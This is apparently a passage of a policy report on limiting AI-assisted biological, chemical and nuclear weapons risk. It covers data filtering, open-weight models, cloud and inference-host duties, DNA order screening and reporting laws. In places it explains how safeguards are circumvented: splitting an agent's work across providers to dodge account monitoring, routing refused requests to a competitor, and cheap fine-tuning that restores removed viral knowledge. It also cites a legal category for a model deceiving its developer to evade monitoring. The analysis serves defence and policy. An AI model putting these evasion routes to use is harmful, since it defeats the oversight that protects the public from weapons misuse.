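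Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of the same protein model, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. As model size increased, models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations.

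That average covers large differences between virus families. In the largest model, most of the decline in predicting mutations was for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed. A developer could truthfully report a large average drop even if the model's predictions for a virus of particular concern were almost unaffected.

Fine-tuning on the removed families restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The sequences are mostly public, so an attacker would not face the data-assembly cost that O'Brien and colleagues expect for text. The cost of fine-tuning rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle in much larger models. However, they measured predictions about viral proteins, and nobody has established how these translate into an ability to cause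 harm.

### Controlling the data itself

In the same experiments, leaving some viral families out of the training data had little effect on how well the model handled the others. A model apparently needs data on a family to perform well on it, so restricting who can get that data might work better than asking each developer to leave it out. Maiwald and colleagues suggest such restrictions as a possible complement to filtering.

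A memo from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, EBRC (2026), calls for federal "managed-access infrastructure" to make biological data widely available while protecting sensitive parts from misuse. Such a system could leave most sequences open to everyone, require a verified identity for some, and let researchers analyse the most sensitive measurements only on a secure computer that prevents copying. This would do little about sequences that thousands of people have already downloaded. It would be more useful for new data, such as measurements of how mutations change a dangerous virus.

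In September 2026, OpenAI endorsed two bills before the US Congress that deal with biological data. It said the bills would help prevent AI from accelerating the threat of biological weapons, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. The bills' stated purposes are more about supplying data than screening it.

The Web of Biological Data Act would have the Secretary of Energy set up a single point where researchers can get high-quality biological data, according to a summary by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026). The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards that make biological data usable for AI. It would also set minimum requirements for data from certain federally funded research,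 according to NSCEB's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026).

Neither summary mentions a duty for AI developers to screen their training data or for providers to monitor users. The link to biosecurity is indirect. A single entry point would make it convenient to check who is requesting sensitive data, and the EBRC memo connects its proposal to the planned Web. Without such checks, the two bills could make it easier to train a capable biological model for any purpose.

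### What a duty could demand and how to inspect it

A duty to screen training data would have to fall on the developer, because a provider that runs someone else's model may never have seen the data. It would have to apply mainly to future models, since removing text from a finished model's dataset does not change the model unless the developer retrains it. If the duty covered only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, it would miss many biological models, which are comparatively small.

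The least demanding screening duty would require developers to disclose what they filter. They currently disclose little. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for its open-weight model, but Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep the details of their training secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filters for duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for the future. A developer using only the listed filters could truthfully say that it "filters for safety" without having removed anything about weapons. A useful disclosure would give the subjects covered, the filtering threshold, the share of text removed and the results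 of tests on the finished model.

A stronger duty would let an inspector examine the filtered dataset under a confidentiality agreement. Random samples would not be enough, because an inspector who read 100,000 documents and found nothing hazardous could conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than 0.003% of the dataset was hazardous. In a dataset of 410 million documents, that would allow up to about 12,300 hazardous documents, half as many as *Deep Ignorance* used to retrain its models.

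Scanning everything is more practical. That team's filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors, which would cost roughly $11,500 at the $4 per processor-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. A dataset 30 times as large would cost about $350,000 to scan, which a large developer could afford. The inspector should use a different classifier from the developer's, because the same one would miss the same documents. The inspector would also need evidence that the developer trained on the dataset it presented, such as training records that match a digital fingerprint of the data.

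An inspector can also test the finished model. A low score on hazardous questions might mean only that the developer suppressed the knowledge after training, which is easy to undo. To check, the inspector could fine-tune a copy on harmless text, as *Deep Ignorance* did, and see whether the knowledge comes back. The fine-tuning would require no hazardous text. It would not require the training data either, so trade secrets would not be a reason for the developer to refuse the test.

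## Stand-alone agents and downloaded models

A downloaded model retains the effects of refusal training and data screening because both shape its parameters. Providers run classifiers, account monitoring and identity checks separately from the model, so these help only if some company still sees the text or knows the user, which depends on where the agent runs.

### Three ways to run an agent

An agent consists of a model and a program that calls it repeatedly, gives it the results of each step and lets it use tools such as a web browser. The program runs on almost any computer, but the model may not. Beam, the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 250 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary desktop computer has. Anyone who wants to run Beam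 privately has to buy or rent a large server, and anyone who can't do that has to use a smaller model.

When a user runs a downloaded model on their own server, no outside company sees what the model reads or writes. If the server is rented, a cloud company owns the machine but usually sees none of the text. A user can also run only the agent program on their own machine and have it send parts of the task to several providers' models, so that each provider sees only the part it receives.

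| Method | User's own hardware | Rented cloud hardware | Parts sent to several providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifiers | Nothing, unless the user installs one | Nothing on a bare server; harmful text on a managed service | Parts that look harmful on their own |
| Account monitoring | Nothing after the download | Payments, running time and network traffic, but not text on a bare server | Each provider's share of the activity |
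| Identity checks | At most, who downloaded the model | Who rents the server | Who holds each account; the link between accounts only if providers compare names |
| Data screening | Limits what the model knows until someone retrains it or supplies the missing text | The same | Limits only what all the models lack |

The owner of private hardware can switch off a classifier running on it, so the classifier can help a business stop misuse by its customers but can't stop misuse by the owner. On rented hardware, a cloud company can check the text on a managed service but not on a bare server.

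Splitting a task between providers weakens account monitoring most. In the earlier example, where each flag multiplied the odds by five, twelve flags on one account raised the odds to about 24 to one. If the attacker splits the work among four providers and each records three flags, each calculates odds of only 1 in 80,000 and has no reason to investigate. The platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 similarly divided its traffic, sending a competitor the requests that Claude would refuse. Verified names would let the four providers add up their flags, but only if they could compare customers.

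Data screening is also weaker here, because its effect depends on the least careful developer. If three developers remove virology from their training data and a fourth does not, the agent can send its virology questions to the fourth developer's model.

An agent on private hardware still has to contact other services to search the literature or order supplies. A search engine receives only scattered queries from it, but a company that sells it something has to know what to send and where.

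### How far open models trail closed ones

The smaller the capability gap between open-weight and closed models, the less reason attackers have to use a provider that could catch them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures the gap by finding when a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's current score on an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 it reported that the lag had averaged four months since January. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

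Single comparisons are less precise than that average. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. In Epoch's data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level about five months earlier. But Kimi's uncertainty range is 148 to 159, which extends from slightly below GPT-5's score to slightly above GPT-5.5's.

Other estimates are mostly longer. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, says the lag on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released its R1 model. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch's figure would give a lag of nearly eight months. The same analysis cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because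 the outside services that run open models for them may run the models badly. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

None of these figures is specific to biology, where the gap may be smaller. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes tests OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge related to biological risk, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data. The tests measured how well the model resisted tampering, so either the filter left much of this knowledge in place or the model regained it through tampering.

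A patient user can also narrow the gap. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, point out that a weaker model often catches up when it uses more computation per answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Better software built around a model can have a similar effect, and it spreads freely once published.

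The lag also affects how long reassuring findings stay relevant. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which 153 people attempted laboratory tasks that model parts of a virology workflow. Access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their success. With a lag of four to eight months, open-weight models would have reached that level between late 2025 and early 2026, so the trial is decent evidence about open models from that period but poor evidence about later ones. In another study, on biosecurity tasks done entirely at a computer, novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

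On these figures, a classifier on a closed model delays an attacker's access to a given ability by some months. The delay is still useful, particularly if governments use it to strengthen physical checks.

### What a developer can do before release

A developer cannot recall a model after release, so it has to find problems beforehand. But David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang).

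Many developers ask whether their model adds anything to what people can already download. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes how Meta tested an open coding model, mostly with existing question sets on biology, chemistry and laboratory troubleshooting. The model did no better than similar open models such as gpt-oss-120b, and the report concludes that releasing it is unlikely to raise the risk of a catastrophe.

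This argument is reasonable for one model, because an attacker who already has gpt-oss gains little from an equally capable model, but it works badly as a rule for the whole industry. Suppose every developer may release a model that scores one point above the best one available, because one point is negligible. After 20 releases, the best open model has gained 20 points, even though each developer judged the risk it added to be negligible. A regulator could avoid this with a fixed limit based on what a model would let a novice do.

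Developers also report how often a model refuses. In Reflection's own tests, which average over many kinds of harm, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These rates apply to the model as Reflection released it. Anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away, so the more useful test for an open-weight model measures what it does after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

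Such a test needs a description of the attacker. Zhang, in what began as a master's project, proposes six characteristics, including knowledge of the field, money and available time. A novice with a weekend and a funded team with a year will get very different results from the same model, so a report that omits which one the testers imitated is hard to interpret. Goemans and colleagues likewise suggest asking what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, because no developer can find the limit of what is possible.

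If the tests leave doubts, the developer can host the model on its own servers for a few months before publishing the parameters. During that time it can watch how people misuse the model, improve the safeguards and cancel the release if necessary. It could also give the makers of DNA screening software early access. The developer would lose some of its lead over competitors, and several months of logs may contain no real attackers. Still, hosting the model first is one of the few ways to learn from actual use before a release that cannot be reversed.

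Specialised biological tools are harder to cover because rules for large AI companies would miss those that small research groups publish. Chan and colleagues describe an inventory of 1,107 such tools in 76 countries. The inventory's researchers closely examined 57 leading tools, and 61.5% of the ones they considered potentially dangerous were fully open source.

### Duties for download sites

Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites, so these sites are an obvious place to impose a duty. A site could require published test results before hosting a model, ask downloaders for identification, or remove altered versions that no longer refuse any requests.

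Removing versions altered to eliminate refusals would probably do the most good with the fewest drawbacks. They appeal mainly to people who couldn't make the alteration themselves, and AI might help novices most. The site can easily find many of these versions because uploaders advertise the missing refusals. Researchers who study safeguards sometimes need them, so the site would have to offer these researchers some form of access.

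Identity checks at download would achieve less. If ten million people download a model and ten of them want a weapon, an investigator cannot identify the ten from a list of names. The list would help only after something else had raised suspicion, and it would omit people who got the file from a friend or another site. The site would also hold a record of who downloaded which model, which could embarrass or endanger users in some countries.

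### Duties for inference services

An inference service runs open-weight models for paying customers who lack the hardware. It has access to every prompt and answer, so it is a provider, and a screening duty could apply to it as it would to OpenAI. It can also use probes, which a model's developer could train and publish with the weights.

The main obstacle is competition. Many services offer the same model, so a customer who dislikes one company's checks can switch to another without losing anything. *How far behind are open models* mentions that services that keep no data already attract testers who want to keep their questions secret. Services that followed a voluntary standard would therefore lose some customers, while a legal duty would at least cover all the services in one country.

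### Duties for cloud companies

A company that rents out bare servers has no text to screen, but it knows a good deal about how its customers use the machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists what such companies already record for billing and maintenance, including the type and number of chips, the hours of use, the power consumed and the network traffic. Researchers have used this kind of data to train classifiers that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested how well these classifiers work when customers disguise what they are doing.

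Recognising large training runs does little to find someone who wants to misuse a finished model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. The longest fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance*, with 6.9 billion parameters and 305 million tokens, therefore took

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, nearly 800,000 times as many. Running a model takes even fewer operations. Beam activates 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token, at about two operations per parameter, so an agent that writes 10 million tokens with it uses around 5 × 10^17 operations. To the cloud company, this workload looks like that of a small firm's customer service chatbot.

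Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a legal threshold. This protects privacy because the companies wouldn't look at data or code, but by these calculations, it would miss both the agent and the fine-tuning. Meters built into the chips would have the same weakness, since they count operations without identifying their purpose. No working version of these meters exists yet, and Ansari cites an estimate of up to eight years before they would be common enough to matter.

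Customer verification is more practical. A 2023 US executive order would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, and Ansari treats it as a precedent. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after President Biden signed it, so it provides little evidence of how well such checks work. Each company can run these checks without much difficulty, but a rejected customer can go to another host or another country, and a verified name does not reveal what an agent is doing. Limiting verification to customers who rent enough hardware for the largest models would let most people who want to stay anonymous do so, but would miss anyone who needs only a smaller one.

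The most intrusive option is to look inside a particular customer's server. Searching every customer's server would be indefensible, because a detector that wrongly flagged 0.05% of 10 million customers would flag 5,000 innocent people and businesses. Targeted inspection starts from a lead, such as a DNA order that a supplier could not explain. If one lead in 100 is real, the host still opens the data of 99 innocent customers for each attacker. Their servers may hold medical records or trade secrets, so an independent authority such as a court should probably approve each inspection.

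There may also be no readable record of how the model was used. A bare server does not log prompts unless the customer sets that up. The customer can encrypt the disk, and some chips also encrypt data in memory, which prevents the host from reading it while the model runs. The customer can also delete the whole server after a few hours. A workable duty would require hosts to keep identity and billing records for a set period, and to preserve a copy of a disk when an authority asks.

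Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, list cloud companies among the points where governments could intervene when checks on models fall short. They accept that some of the practical and legal barriers may be insurmountable, which seems likely for a single agent running a downloaded model.

### Screening DNA orders

An agent can design a DNA sequence on a private computer, but making the molecule requires a synthesis company or a DNA synthesizer. Chan and colleagues consider this step the critical control point between digital design and physical biology. Screening for misuse is also much easier for a DNA supplier than for a chatbot provider. The supplier receives far fewer orders than a popular chatbot receives messages, each order has a delivery address, and delaying a suspicious order by a day does much less harm than delaying a chatbot's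 answers that long.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains how his own and other DNA companies screen orders. Software compares each order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decide whether to make the DNA. Gammack says screening costs money and delays some orders, so companies that skip it may win business from those that don't.

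The United States tightened its rules on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers.
- An approved supplier has to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the federal standards agency NIST has verified. It must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
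- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

NIST will also test the screening systems by attacking them, whereas suppliers previously vouched for themselves. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, had attacked its classifiers in a similar way. Anthropic's testing took place under a voluntary agreement, but a DNA supplier that wants approval will have to be tested. The record-keeping rule is also much stricter than AI companies' usual practice. OpenAI usually deletes its API logs after 30 days, so a DNA company that becomes suspicious in June may have complete records of an order when the chatbot conversation from April no longer exists.

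The policy's biggest gap is that it applies only through federal funding. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone, and a lone attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant. Suppliers may find it simpler to screen all their customers, but nothing requires them to. The policy also does not take full effect until October 2027, and by then open-weight models may well match the closed models of early 2027.

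*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises further doubts from biologists who spoke to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a way around the check. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy covers only new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones but does not require it. She also pointed out that researchers can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, though he wasn't sure NIST would get the money to do its part.

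A Senate bill from January 2026 would have the Secretary of Commerce require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who signed an open letter in June asking for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Their support is less generous than it looks, because the burden would fall mainly on DNA companies, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes. But many of those companies also want the law, since it would bind their less careful competitors.

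A national law would still not cover suppliers abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers and recommends that the American and Chinese governments discuss screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects trade measures to be more effective than diplomacy. If the United States let only suppliers that screen sell to its market, many foreign companies would adopt screening to keep their American customers. This would work best for large exporters and have little effect on suppliers that sell only in their own countries.

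#### When AI redesigns a sequence

Screening software that looks for similarity to known threats can miss proteins redesigned with AI tools, because their sequences look unfamiliar while their function may stay the same. In a computer-based test published in *Science* in October 2025, some redesigned sequences got past the software that suppliers used. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the researchers did not show that any of these proteins would be dangerous. The software's makers distributed fixes before the paper appeared.

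The episode is encouraging because a handful of companies could fix the problem for a large part of the industry. It also shows that a system that passes a test one year may not perform as well the next. A law would have to require regular retests, as the American policy partly does by having NIST maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test screening systems by attacking them. The software itself can be free, since SecureDNA screens orders at no charge and IBBIS gives away a similar tool, but suppliers still have to pay the staff who investigate matches.

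#### How much coverage is enough

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a given order, 72% of all suppliers would catch it (0.8 × 0.9).

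A buyer who chose one supplier at random would succeed 28% of the time. If the buyer ordered from three randomly chosen suppliers, the chance that at least one would fill the order is 1 − 0.72^3, or about 63%. Refusals alone would therefore not stop a persistent buyer, even when coverage sounds high. But the chance that at least one supplier would catch the order is 1 − 0.28^3, or about 98%. If suppliers report what they catch, each further attempt makes the buyer easier to find.

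Monrad and colleagues also want policies to leave buyers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This conflicts somewhat with public accountability, because attackers could use a published list of companies that failed a test to choose a supplier. A regulator could publish how many companies failed and keep their names confidential until they have fixed the problem.

Operators of automated laboratories, like DNA suppliers, can see an agent's physical work. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in 2026 and tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing a protein, though people were still needed to keep the laboratory running. An attacker without a laboratory might want to use such a service, and its operator could check the customer and the experiment before starting the robots.

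### Chemical precursors and nuclear material

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Member states must declare plants that handle more than set amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can visit them. The negotiators mainly wanted to stop governments from building arsenals. For the chemicals with the widest industrial use, the duty to declare a plant starts at 30 tonnes a year, so control of small private purchases depends on national licences and attentive sellers.

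Sellers, like AI providers, have difficulty judging who their customers are. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, bought chemicals through companies it controlled, so checking that the customer was a registered business would have raised no alarm. Asking why such a business needed that combination and quantity of chemicals would have helped more, and amounts to account monitoring applied to purchases. A buyer can spread orders among sellers just as an agent can spread questions among AI providers, so sellers also need a way to compare orders.

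The lists have the same weakness as DNA databases because they name only known substances. The convention bans any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, but most of its declarations and inspections concern listed ones. A model that generates unfamiliar toxic molecules could make the lists less complete. Anyone making such a molecule would still need starting materials and a laboratory, and would risk poisoning themselves.

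Nuclear controls depend least on knowing what anyone asked an AI model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks a plant's records much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors therefore check whether the difference is larger than measurement error can explain. Seals and cameras help show whether someone moved material between inspections. Ansari recommends a similar standard for monitoring AI chips, under which tampering with the equipment can be possible as long as it leaves evidence.

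States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept these checks on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises accept them only on the material they volunteer, so the security of their weapons material depends mostly on their own guards and accounting.

Hospitals and factories in most countries hold radioactive sources that could be used in radiological weapons. The IAEA's code of conduct for securing these sources is not legally binding, and how well they are protected varies with national law and the care each site takes.

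## What the law requires of providers now

No US federal statute requires an AI company to restrict or report questions about making weapons, as CybersecAsia points out, so OpenAI was free to ban the users who asked ChatGPT about biological weapons without telling any authority. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but these mostly require incident reports, in which a company tells an authority that something has gone wrong with a model or that the model has contributed to serious harm. Very few laws require user reports, in which a company tells an authority about a person who may be seeking a weapon. China's rules on generative AI are the main example.

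| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident, such as a death | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
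| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, for large developers |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
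| China's generative AI measures | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Illegal content, or a user's illegal activity | No fixed number of days | "Relevant competent authorities" | Penalties under other laws, or suspension of the service |

### The European duty to reduce risks

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies under them since August 2026. The rules cover "providers", meaning companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name. A hosting service that only runs someone else's model is usually not a provider.

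The EU AI Act's strictest rules for models cover those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, and the Commission can add others. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists the risk that a model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to develop or obtain.

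Of the duties in the EU AI Act, the duty to reduce risks comes closest to a duty to screen for misuse. The Act doesn't mention classifiers, but if a developer knows its model can help a novice grow a pathogen and does nothing about it, the developer would struggle to show compliance. If the Commission finds a serious systemic risk, it can ask the developer for specific safeguards, restrict the model or take it off the market. The Commission could therefore make one company run a biology classifier even though no general law requires classifiers.

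A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter makes CBRN weapons one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The chapter's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting some access to vetted users. Signing is voluntary, and a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

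Under the chapter, signatories should also monitor a model after release to learn how risky it is. Suggested methods include logging that protects users' privacy and collecting information about breaches of the developer's usage rules. A company could do this with statistics from millions of conversations, without deciding whether any one account holder was dangerous.

The Code requires companies to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to health, property or the environment within fifteen. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. After a biological attack, the company might not learn this until months after the first infections, or might never learn it.

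### Three American states, one definition

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, are "large" and have extra duties.

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four events:

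- Someone gains access to the model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer or user loses control of the model, and a person dies or is injured.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

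A weapon built with a chatbot's help would normally fall under the second event, which is harm resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things, such as giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. Because the second event requires harm, an attempt that harms nobody is not an incident.

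SB 53's 24-hour rule is narrower than a general duty to warn because it applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, the law would not require a company to notify anyone if a reviewer found a credible plan to release a pathogen next week, because no harm would have occurred yet. The rule would apply after a first release if more people were about to be infected.

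Two other parts of the definition are uncertain. If an attacker aims to kill hundreds but poisons three people, it is unclear whether this counts as harm from a catastrophic risk or whether the harm itself must reach the 50-person level. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form elsewhere. Since much of the relevant biology is in published papers, a developer could argue that its model added nothing. That argument would be weaker if the model had spent weeks correcting the attacker's laboratory mistakes, because published papers don't provide that kind of help.

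SB 53 may do more about screening through a different duty, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they reduce catastrophic risks, and to comply with it. If a developer promises in its framework to use a classifier for biological weapons, switching the classifier off would violate state law. But the developer decides what to promise, and can weaken the promise later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

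The law also protects staff who assess or manage the risk of these incidents. The company may not punish them for telling the state Attorney General or a federal authority that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. This would probably protect an employee who reported that the company had secretly disabled its classifiers. It less clearly covers a reviewer who reports a banned user, because the danger in that case comes mainly from the user, not the company.

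#### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions of a frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident as California's law. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, gives the effective date as 1 January 2027 and calls the Act's shorter reporting deadline a marked departure from California's law. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so they cannot wait for their investigation to finish.

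The first version of the RAISE Act defined reportable incidents more broadly, also covering unauthorised use of a model and critical failures of its controls where these showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under that version, a user who got past the safeguards and obtained serious help with a weapon might have triggered a report even if nobody was hurt. The amended version adopted California's definition, which made it simpler for companies to follow both laws but removed the part most relevant to failed weapons projects.

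Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws. Reports go to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The penalties match New York's, and only the Attorney General can enforce them, as Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* notes.

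Illinois adds a compulsory outside audit, the first in the United States. It applies to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the annual audits begin in January 2028 and that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

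An auditor could check whether the classifiers described in a company's framework are running, at what threshold and on which products. Nobody outside the companies can do that now. The audit would be much less useful if the company had promised only "appropriate monitoring" in its framework, because almost any system would satisfy that.

#### Companies the thresholds leave out

The three state laws cover whoever trained the model. The duties for Claude on Amazon Bedrock therefore fall on Anthropic, not AWS. An inference service that runs downloaded models has no duties under these laws unless it has trained a frontier model itself.

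The thresholds probably exclude many open-weight models too. To reach the American threshold, at six operations per active parameter for each token, Reflection would have needed to train Beam on

10^26 / (6 × 23.4 billion) ≈ 710 trillion tokens.

Developers that publish training token counts for their large models mostly report tens of trillions. The European threshold is a tenth as high, but Beam would still need about 71 trillion tokens to reach it. This is a rough estimate because other kinds of training also count. Still, models that activate a small share of their parameters are more likely to stay below a compute threshold, even though they can be highly capable.

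### China's duty to report users

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. They cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API, whether or not the company trained the model. The Measures therefore come close to placing the duty on whichever company can see the conversation.

Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating or transmitting it, correct the problem, for example by retraining the model, and report to the authorities. A provider that finds a user engaged in illegal activity must take action, such as warning the user or restricting or ending the service, and must keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. The duty to report applies regardless of the number of victims or whether the user succeeds.

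The measures do not define how certain the provider must be or how many days it has to report. They also require the provider to protect users' inputs and forbid it from unlawfully keeping records that identify a user. A provider that keeps everything in case it needs to report someone could therefore violate the measures.

Article 14 applies only to what a provider finds, but other Chinese rules push providers to look for it. A 2024 technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, called for keyword filters or classifiers on users' inputs, and for measures such as suspension when a user entered illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day. This very simple form of account monitoring would suspend virologists as well as attackers.

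China's rules are a poor template for a narrow CBRN law because they cover all illegal content, including political speech. They also don't apply to Chinese models run outside China. A company that offers a DeepSeek model to the public in Shanghai may have to report a user, but if someone in Toronto downloads the same model and runs it themselves, there is no provider to report them.

### Britain and Canada

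The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. The AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with developers and has no legal power to demand access or safeguards. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires some services to deal with illegal content, but Parliament wrote it mainly for social networks and search engines, so it is poorly suited to private conversations with a chatbot.

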